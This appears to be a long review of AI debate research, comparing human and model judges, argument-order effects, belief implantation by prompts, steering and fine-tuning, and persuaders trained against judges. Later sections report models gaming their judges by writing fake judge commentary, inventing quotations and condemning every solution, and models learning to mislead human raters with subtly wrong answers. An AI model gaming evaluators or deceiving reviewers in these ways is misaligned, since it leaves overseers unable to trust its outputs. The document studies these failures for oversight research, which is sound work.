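The reversals suggest that guessing again explains little of the gain. A person who guesses again is as likely to drop a right answer as a wrong one. People changed 11% of their right answers, so new guesses should have corrected about 11% of the wrong ones, or 6 of 54, but people corrected 19. On these figures, new guesses account for about 2 of the 16 percentage points. The estimate is rough because it depends on four harmful reversals. A control group that answered twice without reading any arguments would have measured the effect directly.

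A low start also leaves more mistakes to correct. The gain depends on three quantities:

gain = c × (1 − a) − h × a

Here *a* is the judge's accuracy before the arguments, *c* is the share of wrong answers the judge corrects, and *h* is the share of right answers the judge gives up. For the main debate group, the gain is 0.352 × 0.587 − 0.105 × 0.413, or 16.3 points. A group with the same *c* and *h* that started at 50% would have gained about 12 points.

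The group experiments provide better evidence. Another 232 people read a debate and answered again on their own before discussing it with anyone, which repeats the main experiment with a fairer start. They went from 51.3% to 59.1%, a gain of about 8 points. They came from two conditions, and neither condition's gain was significant on its own.

Across all three groups, 157 of 324 people (48.5%) were right before the debate and 190 (58.6%) were right after it. The result after the debate is clearly better than guessing. Debate seems to help people with these questions, but 10 percentage points is probably a better estimate of the benefit than 16.

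### Most models began with the right answer

Carro and colleagues tested eight models without giving them any belief about the topic. The models judged nearly all the debates twice, with the order of the arguments swapped.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, main group | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
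| People, all three groups | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |
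| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | – | – |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | – | – |

In debate, only GPT-5.2's rise in accuracy (p = .044) and Gemma's fall (p < .01) were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate in both debate and consultancy, and its fall in consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, was also significant (p = .041).

The change in accuracy alone supports the title's claim fairly well. But Gemini 3 Flash began at 92.9%, so it could not have gained more than about 7 points. The last two columns allow a fairer comparison. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each corrected a larger share of their wrong answers than people did, and they gave up a smaller share of their right ones.

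The formula makes the gain depend heavily on starting accuracy. If GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 had started at 41.3%, as people did, and had switched answers at the same rates as they actually did, GPT-5.2 would have gained about 25 points and Claude Sonnet 4 about 6. If people had started at 85% and switched at the rates of the main group, they would have lost about 4 points, because they would have had many right answers to give up and few wrong ones to correct.

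These figures aren't predictions. A model that gets most answers right probably makes its mistakes on the hardest questions, and people who knew 85% of the answers would presumably be harder to mislead. The models' correction rates are also based on very few mistakes. GPT-5.2's 30 wrong verdicts may come from as few as 15 questions, since it judged each debate twice. But the calculation shows that a gain of 16 points from one starting level and a gain of 6 from another are weak evidence about which judge handles arguments better.

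Carro and colleagues think the models' prior knowledge left them little room to improve. This would also explain why their results differ from those of Khan and colleagues, whose model judges couldn't see the stories and so had much more to gain from a debate.

A developer who needs correct labels would still do better on these questions with the commercial models than with people, even when keeping only people's most confident verdicts. People who were at least 85% confident after reading a debate were right 75% of the time, and they made up little more than a quarter of the judges. Claude Sonnet 4, the least accurate of the commercial models, was right in 79% of all its verdicts.

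Press coverage has given the opposite impression. *Cuando las máquinas con IA discuten entre si* (2026), a report in the Argentine newspaper Perfil, ran under a headline about humans keeping the advantage. It gave people's scores before and after debate but none for the models, so readers could not see that the models were more accurate.

### The small models favoured whichever argument came first

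Debate most clearly harmed the three small models' judgments, mostly because of the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, but 42.4% of the time when the same argument came second. Gemma's scores were 67.7% and 27.3%.

Llama's accuracy before the debate was 74.4%, so it gained about 9 points in one order and lost 32 in the other. Gemma's accuracy fell slightly in one order and sharply in the other. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear effect of order in a similar test.

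A developer can detect this weakness without knowing the right answers. If a judge picks whichever side speaks first, swapping the order will reverse its verdict, and the developer can discard both verdicts. That would leave fewer labels, though probably more accurate ones. This check wouldn't help when a judge picks the false side in both orders.

### Some statements may have the wrong label

The researchers wrote the statements from specialist sources, but no experts in the relevant fields checked them. Some pairs are less clear-cut than their "true" and "false" labels suggest. The false statement about US policy is partly right, because Congress funded the development of a supersonic airliner, the Boeing 2707, until 1971. The true statement also has a weakness, because the honest debater dated the US ban to 1973 and Concorde's first commercial flights to 1976, so the ban came before the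 market it supposedly held back.

One of the general beliefs is also open to dispute. The dataset labels the belief that 3D printing cannot yet make human organs as false, but a specialist might object that printed tissue isn't the same as a working organ.

Doubtful labels affect the scores of accurate judges most. After debate, only 8 of Gemini 3 Flash's 198 verdicts differed from the answer key. If four of the questions had the wrong label, the model might have made no real mistakes. A few wrong labels would affect people's scores much less, because people were wrong about four times in ten.

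### What happened when researchers told models to believe something false

To compare people and models from a similar starting point, Carro and colleagues tried to give the models false beliefs. They put a general belief into each model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. Each commercial model judged the debates once with the true belief and once with the false one. This lowered the models' average accuracy before the debate to between 50% and 54%.

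| Judge | True belief: before → after | False belief: before → after | Average: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, main group | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
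| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

GPT-5.2's average accuracy rose by only 1 point because debate made it 13 points more accurate when it started with the true belief but 11 points less accurate when it started with the false one. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy moved in the same directions by smaller amounts. Two of the five models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, improved whether they started with the true or the false belief, and their overall gains of 7 and 10 points were statistically significant.

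The 45 people with a false belief gained 24 points, more than any model did. They still ended below 50%, and the gain wasn't significant for this group alone.

Consultancy had the reverse effect on Claude Sonnet 4. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when assigned the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% when assigned the false one. These results are consistent with the model tending to defer to a lone advocate, whereas a debate always gave it some reasons to keep its assigned belief.

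The researchers tried harder to change the beliefs of the three small models. They added a demographic description to the prompt, and they also altered the models' internal activity, a method they call persona capping. They had each model answer questions as characters who would probably hold the true belief, such as an astronomer, or the false one, such as someone afraid of flying. From these answers they calculated a direction, *v*, in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the character. While the model was judging, they then adjusted its activity, *h*, as follows:

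new *h* = *h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − τ, 0)

The product *h*·*v* measures how strongly the model's current activity points in the character's direction. If the product is below the threshold τ, the adjustment raises it to τ, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

Persona capping alone worked poorly. With it, the models' answers before the debate matched the intended belief 58% of the time, compared with 76% with the system prompt alone and 79% with all three methods together. Debate didn't significantly improve any small model's accuracy under any of these methods. With the false belief in its system prompt, Qwen's accuracy fell from 44.7% to 13.5%.

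### Did the models believe it?

A person who thinks that supersonic aircraft don't exist has never learned otherwise, whereas a model given that belief in its system prompt has probably learned about Concorde in training and is following an instruction. If so, its verdict after the debate may depend more on how it interprets the instruction than on how it weighs the arguments.

The model judges' instructions conflict. The system prompt instructs the judge to respond "authentically from this perspective". After the debate, another prompt requires it to rely only on its assigned belief and the arguments, and to ignore its general knowledge, but also allows it to change its mind if the debate gives strong enough reasons. A model that recognises a false argument because it knows some aviation history is therefore supposed to disregard that knowledge, a rule that people were not given. Carro and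 colleagues acknowledge that this conflict may explain part of the mixed results.

The ban on general knowledge might also matter for the other experiments. If the models without an assigned belief were also told not to use general knowledge, some may have discarded right answers they would otherwise have kept.

Other research suggests that a prompt rarely produces anything like a real belief. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used persuasive system prompts to give a Llama model false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. The model applied them in related tasks, but often abandoned them when a second model argued against them for four turns. Its internal activity for these facts also differed from that for facts it had learned in training.

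Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a stricter test, counting a response as belief only if the model acted on the false fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. An ordinary Qwen model passed on 9% of simple questions. It often acted on the false fact but almost always attributed it to the prompt. Words such as "false" and "wrong" were also more prominent in its internal activity when the prompt contained a false fact than when it did not.

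Neither experiment tested models as judges of a debate. But the Llama model in Slocum and colleagues' experiment often gave in to arguments, while most judges in the debate study who held false beliefs kept them. The instruction to stay in character is a likely reason for the difference.

A better test would be to train the false belief into the judge. Slocum and colleagues did this by fine-tuning a model on thousands of invented articles and textbook passages that presented a false claim as true. The resulting beliefs usually survived a debate with another model, and the trained model sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. This suggests that debate might correct even fewer false beliefs if models really held them. The fine-tuning was less reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge, and the claim that no aircraft can reliably fly faster than sound may be one of them.

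Training a separate model for each false belief is slow. Sutradhar and Roger instead trained one model on documents about 10,000 false facts, each preceded by its fact in a special tag. When they put a new false fact in the tag, the model treated it as its own knowledge in 86% of answers to simple questions. When challenged, it held its beliefs less firmly than models trained on a single fact did, which is a drawback for a persuasion experiment.

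### Does the size of the capability gap explain the results?

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not too much weaker. They draw on 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, in which debate lowered the accuracy of both the weakest judge and the judge that was as strong as the debaters. If they are right, Claude Sonnet 4 was too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5 to benefit much from its arguments, and the small models were too weak to assess them.

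The account does not easily explain why some judges benefited. GPT-5.2 is newer and generally stronger than Claude Sonnet 4, so it should have been closer to the debaters and gained less. Carro and colleagues assume that the gap with the debaters was widest for people, yet people improved while the small models got worse.

The authors rightly call their explanation tentative. They compared judges that already differed in ability but didn't vary the size of the gap, and people and models differ in many other ways, such as how familiar they are with judging arguments. The only evidence about gap size among people is that those with low confidence before the debate gained about 4 points more than those with high confidence. That difference could easily be due to chance, and low confidence is at best a rough sign of a larger gap.

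Debate can add to a judge's knowledge, but it can't do much for a judge who assesses arguments badly. The people in this study knew little about the topics but could usually follow a short argument in plain English. The small models started with more right answers than people did, but the order of the arguments swayed them heavily. This difference may explain why people gained and small models lost, regardless of which is further from the debaters in overall ability.

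Elasky and colleagues propose a more exact condition, that the critic classifies answers better than the judge does. But they warn that this condition doesn't fully carry over to debates with assigned sides, where one debater has to defend the false answer even if it can identify the true one. It would still be useful to know how many of the hundred questions Claude Opus 4.5 can answer correctly by itself. If it scores about 95%, it had little information to offer Gemini 3 Flash but a great deal to offer most people. Carro and colleagues chose not to report that figure, because a debater must also be able to argue for a statement it would classify as false.

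## What happens when the persuader is trained against its judge?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers told an already trained model to argue and at most selected its best arguments. When a developer instead trains a model on a judge's verdicts, each verdict changes the model. In a 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind, a model trained without a critic against a weaker judge soon learned to win approval for wrong answers. Adding a critic to the training largely prevented this. None of the experiments below used human judges during training, but models trained against automated stand-ins for people later misled real people.

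### Choosing arguments and changing the model

Reinforcement learning makes whatever won the judge's approval more likely next time, while best-of-N sampling leaves the model unchanged. Suppose a misleading trick appears in one of every 10,000 arguments. With best-of-16, it will appear among the candidates on about one turn in 600, and the model will be no more likely to use it again. In a training run that samples 50,000 arguments, it will appear about five times, and each time it wins approval, it will become more common in later samples.

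Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, add that training can produce behaviour that sampling can't, because the original model would almost never show it. But selection alone can also do harm. On ten programming questions, Arcadia Alignment found that choosing solutions by a single judge's preference raised approval and lowered accuracy.

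### The first trained debaters

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained versions of Anthropic's Claude 2 to argue about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see. Each debater wrote a single argument without reading its opponent's. Training made the debaters more persuasive, but their skill had no strong effect on the judge's accuracy. Training the judge on the right answers at the same time did help, raising its accuracy from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge trained on the same questions without any arguments stayed at about 67%, so the judge trained with arguments had probably become better at assessing them.

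Arnesen, Rein and Michael got a clearer result in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They first fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on verdicts by human judges, because the ordinary version agreed with consultants 72% of the time. They then trained a small Llama model against this judge. Debate training raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points, while consultancy training raised only the share of answers the judge accepted, from 36% to about 50%.

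The two kinds of training also had different effects on how the models argued. Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before training, while trained consultants quoted about 70% fewer, although that drop was barely significant. When Arnesen and colleagues showed the arguments to GPT-4o, which had played no part in training, it largely agreed with the training judge about which debaters were most persuasive (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that much of what they had learned worked only on the judge they had trained against.

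### A lone proposer learned to fool its judge

Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained a model comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the proposer, on competition mathematics. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers never updated. The proposer reasoned in private and then showed the judge a solution. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, and the share of favourable votes was the proposer's reward. By itself, the judge could solve about 67% of the problems. The proposer started slightly below that but soon passed it.

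In the debate version, a copy of the same model acted as a critic and wrote a short criticism before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the right answers only to measure the results, except in one run that rewarded the proposer directly for being correct.

They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely verdicts follow the truth:

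MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects, and FN is the number of right solutions it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge who guesses scores about 0.

In an invented example, a proposer solves 70 of 100 problems. At first the judge accepts 63 of the right solutions and 12 of the wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.53. Later it accepts 69 right ones and 27 wrong ones, and the MCC drops to 0.20. Approval rises from 75% to 96%, although the proposer solves no more problems. The judge's accuracy falls only from 81% to 72%, so accuracy alone would make the damage look smaller.

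The real training curves for the lone proposer looked much like this. Its reward kept rising while the judge's MCC steadily fell. The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose at first, then declined.

| What the proposer trained on | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's votes, no critic | 72.6% | Fell |
| The judge's votes, with a critic | 74.7% | Held up for many more steps |
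| Known right answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

The performance gap recovered is (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%. This compares each method at its peak. A developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when the lone proposer has peaked and would probably train past that point. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider the lasting accuracy more important than the 2-point gain.

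The 45% is a rough figure because it rests on three runs without a critic, four with a critic, and a single run on known answers. If the true score for that single run were at the low end of its estimate (75.9%), the same gain would recover about 65% of the gap. The statistics also treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which overstates how certain the gain is.

The debate runs also trained the proposer more slowly, which could delay judge hacking even without a critic. The researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each model update, by three quarters to keep these runs stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. Training a proposer alone at the same slower pace would show how much of the benefit came from the debate.

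Still, changes in the solutions suggest that the critic mattered. Without a critic, the proposer began to add commentary written as if by the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions included such commentary by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the proposer did not develop the same habits, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

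Simply giving the judge a second solution to compare did not prevent exploitation. The proposer learned to exploit the judge even faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions than when the judge saw only one.

### The critic can fool the judge too

The critic earns its reward when the judge rejects a solution, whether or not the solution is right. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic little room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players.

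Telling the critic to be honest didn't solve the problem. The standard instructions required it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end of training it rarely did, because it got no reward for confirming them.

Training a critic on the right answers was also difficult. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when it was rewarded for that, but it improved only slowly when the reward depended on bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or it may have changed its verdict too rarely.

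Wells and colleagues saw more serious judge hacking by the critic. They trained Qwen3-30B models to debate competition mathematics before a weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer's accuracy rose to between that of a lone proposer and that of a model trained on correct answers. But in debates with four turns, the judge rejected far more correct solutions after the first 50 training steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in emphatic language. Sometimes it agreed at first and attacked only in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. With a judge as strong as the debaters, the problem developed more slowly and was less severe. These results come from one run of each version.

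The proposer probably improved while its judge got worse because this kind of training compares several solutions to the same problem. If the judge accepts 30% of the correct solutions and 10% of the wrong ones, the correct ones still get more reward than average. A harsh judge can therefore still help train the proposer, but a developer who used the same verdicts to approve finished work would reject most of the correct solutions.

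Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies partly to the problems, which the Qwen model could mostly solve before training. The strength of the judge probably matters too. In another test, they weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The lone proposer exploited this judge even sooner, and the critic often won by bluffing, for instance by inventing quotations from the solution.

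Letting the proposer answer the critic made the weakened judge more reliable. The proposer's accuracy then nearly matched what it had reached with the normal judge and a single criticism. The extra turn did not help the normal judge. The proposer spoke last in this version, whereas the critic spoke last in the four-turn debates that Wells and colleagues ran. Neither team tested the effect of who speaks last, so this difference could be a reason their results differed.

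It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a fixed critic was no better than having none. But Wells and colleagues mention then-unpublished work by Arcadia Alignment suggesting that a fixed critic may do better than a trained one.

### People missed more errors after training on a stand-in

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training of this kind also misleads people. Having a person rate every answer during training would have cost too much, so they used three automatic rewards that imitated human approval. Two of these were reward models, one trained on human judges' verdicts from the experiment by Khan and colleagues, and the other on the preferences of people who compare chatbots on a public website, Chatbot Arena.

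For programming, the reward was whether a program passed its two simplest tests. In a pilot, people had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. This crude reward predicted a person's verdict almost as well as another person's verdict did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

People judged the models' answers from before and after training, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version had written each answer. They had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage available, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run.

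| Task and reward | People's verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts from human judges | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the models were trained, the share of answers people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were barely more likely to be correct. With the first reward, people did worse than chance. They spent about as long on each answer as before and wrote slightly more tests for the programs, so they had not become careless. Models trained directly on correctness misled people far less often, so the imperfect reward seems to have caused much of the problem.

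The size of the effect is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were not given the story. The persuader, the model being trained, was given so little of the story that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from that part. The reward model was in effect a judge with an information gap, no verified quotes and no opposing debater.

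Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, but gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the judge hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but the hacking did not return, so the missing text alone can't explain the hacking.

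They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human tests. They also found shortened problem descriptions in the programming task, but the damage there was smaller, affecting roughly a third of the problems. The original study is still good evidence that people can fail to notice when a model has learned to exploit a stand-in for their judgment. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary training on human ratings, with the necessary information available, will produce such a model.

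### Solutions written to convince a small model

The school mathematics experiment by Kirchner and colleagues comes closest to testing people and models on the same trained persuader. The researchers trained a large model, the prover, in two roles. In one, it learned to write wrong solutions that a small model, the verifier, would accept. In the other, a helpful role, it was rewarded for solutions that were both right and convincing. The researchers retrained the verifier before each new round.

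Human contractors had up to 45 seconds to check each solution. As the rounds went on, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. They got worse at spotting the deceptive prover's errors but still caught a fairly high share of them. Early deceptive solutions had several obvious mistakes, while later ones often had a single subtle flaw, such as an equation that didn't match the wording of the problem. The human result for the deceptive prover comes from a pilot that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

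Training a persuader to convince a small model made correct solutions easier for people to check and wrong ones harder, which suggests that people and the small model shared some weaknesses. The effect on people therefore depended on whether the persuader was also rewarded for being right, and a developer can reward correctness only where the answers are known.

A prover trained only to be correct solved more problems than the helpful prover, but its solutions became long and eventually unintelligible, and contractors judged them less accurately. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes having one model solve the problem and a second, the translator, rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. In training, the translator also plays a deceptive role and argues for wrong answers.

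A larger verifier resisted attack after fewer rounds. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate deceptive provers to attack each verifier. After the first round, none defeated a verifier that had used a hundredth of the prover's computing power, even with 8,000 training steps. Two of the three types of attack still worked on a verifier ten times smaller until the fourth round.

### How long can a persuader search for errors?

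A model in training finds its judge's errors by trial and error, so the price of each verdict limits how many errors it can find. Wells and colleagues generated 512 debates per training step and estimated that a 100-step run of 51,200 debates would cost about $250. Wen and colleagues, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, paid people at least $1.50 for each three-minute verdict on a reading question. At that rate, 51,200 human verdicts would cost at least $76,800 and take 2,560 hours.

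Longer training runs widen the difference between the time AI judges and human judges need. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models for up to 1,200 steps in about five days, and AI judges scored at least 1.2 million answers. One person working full time at three minutes per answer would need about 30 years to score that many.

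Persuaders are usually trained against a reward model, which is itself trained on a limited number of human ratings. Human judges seem to have an advantage because no persuader could test arguments on them for as long as it can on a model, but the reward model is as easy to query as any other model judge. It also copies some of the raters' mistakes and adds its own. In practice, then, developers choose between two model judges, one trained on people's ratings and one that follows written instructions, and a persuader can test arguments on either for as long as training continues.

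A long search for a weakness in the judge is especially worthwhile because the same weakness can work on almost any question. When Kenton and colleagues trained a persuader on only a fifth of their problems, its skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than its skill at mathematics did. This may be because the judge has the same weakness on every question, whereas each kind of problem needs different mathematics.

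A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how well it will resist exploitation by a model trained against it. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained some judges to reason before scoring and others to score at once. On existing answers, the two kinds agreed with a stronger reference model to a similar degree. But models trained against the judges that didn't reason soon exploited them, and the reference model's scores for those models' answers fell. Models trained against the reasoning judges earned very high scores from both the judges and the reference model, but they did so with a formula in which they avoided the task and vouched for their own answers.

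The formula also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark, where a small Llama model using it beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in creative writing. A developer who checked the training with a second, stronger model as judge would have concluded that it had gone very well. The researchers discovered the problem by reading the answers.

Human raters may therefore be more useful outside the training loop than inside it. Outside the loop, the persuader isn't rewarded for winning them over, so it can mislead them only with tricks it learned against the model judge that happen to work on people too. Raters who read a sample of its arguments would notice a crude formula like this one, but they would be less likely to notice the subtle errors that people missed in the programming and school mathematics experiments.

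Developers could also retrain the judge as they find its errors. Radhakrishnan did this, as did Kirchner and colleagues, but both relied on known correct answers. Where nobody knows the answers, people or other models would have to supply the new labels. If people did, they would be labelling the output of a model that had already learned to give answers that look right, and the people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* made the most mistakes when judging such a model.

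## Which features of an argument sway people, and which sway models?

A persuader trained against a model judge will also mislead people if both kinds of judge have the same weaknesses. Researchers know a fair amount about what sways each kind, but they have rarely tested people and models on the same material. Only two of the comparisons below did so. In one, the order of the arguments affected people about as little as it affected the best model judge. In the other, people and the larger models broadly agreed on the quality of debate speeches.

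| Feature | People | Models | Same material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Longer, more informative messages changed opinions more | Longer arguments won more debates | No |
| Order | Small effect after a debate | Small for some models, large for others | Yes, the same questions |
| Confident tone | Mixed results | Emphatic criticism won, but tone was not the only difference | No |
| Cited authority | Arguments free to invent facts and sources persuaded best | A stated source can shift verdicts | No |
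| Unverified quotations | Indirect evidence only | Models sometimes believed them despite warnings | No |
| Plausible explanation for a wrong answer | Indirect evidence only | Rejection of wrong answers fell by about 13 points | No |

### Length and the amount of information

Khan and colleagues limited the length of arguments because debaters that wrote more got higher ratings in a test. The test had six debaters, versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo told to write 100, 200 or 300 words, and GPT-4-Turbo judged them on 291 questions. Longer arguments can also contain more evidence, so the test doesn't show how much of the effect came from length alone.

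They tested people differently, by giving both sides the same word limit and varying it between debates. In one practice batch, arguments were 80 to 110 words long in some debates and 300 to 350 in others. People's accuracy stayed within the narrow range of the other batches, so length can't have affected it much. But this test can't show whether people favour the side that writes more. In a survey, 9 of 16 judges said that longer arguments made debates easier to judge.

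There is much more evidence on how the amount of information affects people's opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated subject. Current AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were more persuasive than the various groups of humans, and beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points in the first experiment.

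The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI, but it still led by 4.1 points. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' length and speed, the lead disappeared.

The limits also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved, and it was a better predictor than the number of words. However, the limits changed length, speed and content at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the claims. Fast, long replies may also have left people less time to think of objections.

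Policy proposals have no answer key, so these experiments measured how far persuaders moved people's attitudes, not how often people ended up wrong. The persuaders had no opponent, which makes the setting closer to consultancy than to debate. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points).

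A change of opinion may not lead to a change in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that information helped AI systems change people's attitudes but not their actions, such as signing a petition. In one of its studies, how much people felt they had learned correlated strongly with attitude change (0.85) but not with behaviour (−0.16). A judge gives up nothing by choosing the more believable answer, so the attitude results are probably the better guide to how judges behave.

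A chatbot can give more information without making more false claims. But *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study from the same group, found that the training and prompting methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. The UK AI Security Institute, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, warns against concluding that false claims persuade better. A model that keeps adding claims may run out of facts it can reliably state.

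Newer models may have less of this problem. The chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) made almost three times as many claims per message as those in the 2025 study, and 95.7% of its claims scored above the accuracy threshold. But a persuader can mislead a judge with true claims by leaving out the one that matters, as the consultants did in the reading experiment.

### The order of the arguments

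Khan and colleagues compared the effect of order on people and models using the same 47 questions. Each model judged both orders, while each person saw only one, chosen at random. They found that order affected people about as little as it affected GPT-4-Turbo, and that it affected GPT-3.5-Turbo the most. It had a larger effect on people who answered without any arguments, perhaps because they were mostly guessing.

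In those debates, both sides wrote at the same time. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* also tested debates in which the second speaker could read the first speaker's latest argument before replying. Four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. The second speaker won significantly more often than chance in five of the six pairings. Some of this advantage may be legitimate, because the second speaker had more to respond to and nobody could answer its last argument. The experiment had no human judges, so it doesn't show whether people would favour the second speaker as strongly.

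Order also affected models that decided legal cases. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The real judges had disagreed in every case, so either outcome was defensible. Four AI models wrote arguments for each party. Twenty combinations of model and reasoning setting served as judges, and each read one argument for each party and picked a winner.

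When the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, the share of outcomes that changed ranged from 11% with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge to 58% with GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning. A judge deciding by coin toss would have changed about half. Of the 20 set-ups, five significantly favoured the second position and two favoured the first.

Some outcomes would have changed anyway, because a model doesn't always answer the same question in the same way. If a model gives its usual answer with probability *p*, two separate runs will disagree with this probability:

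chance of disagreement = 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

With no arguments to read, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a large reasoning budget gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two runs would disagree about 6% of the time. Reversing the order changed 18% of its outcomes, which suggests a real effect. GPT-5.1 with low reasoning effort gave its usual answer 89% of the time, so two runs could disagree up to 20% of the time. Reversing the order changed 14% of its outcomes, so order may not have affected it. Repeating each trial in the same order, with the arguments included, would give a better baseline.

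### A better advocate for the same case

Suttle and Lillis mainly wanted to know how much a verdict depends on who argues the case. Each advocate argued for either party at random, so a judge that ignored the arguments should have chosen each advocate about half the time. They measured the departure from an even split as follows:

persuadability = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of trials each advocate won, and *n* is the total number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, persuadability is 50/200, or 0.25. The maximum is 0.5, reached when one advocate wins every trial. Across judges, the score for the most uneven pairing of advocates ranged from 0.13 to 0.41, which means the stronger advocate won between 63% and 91% of trials.

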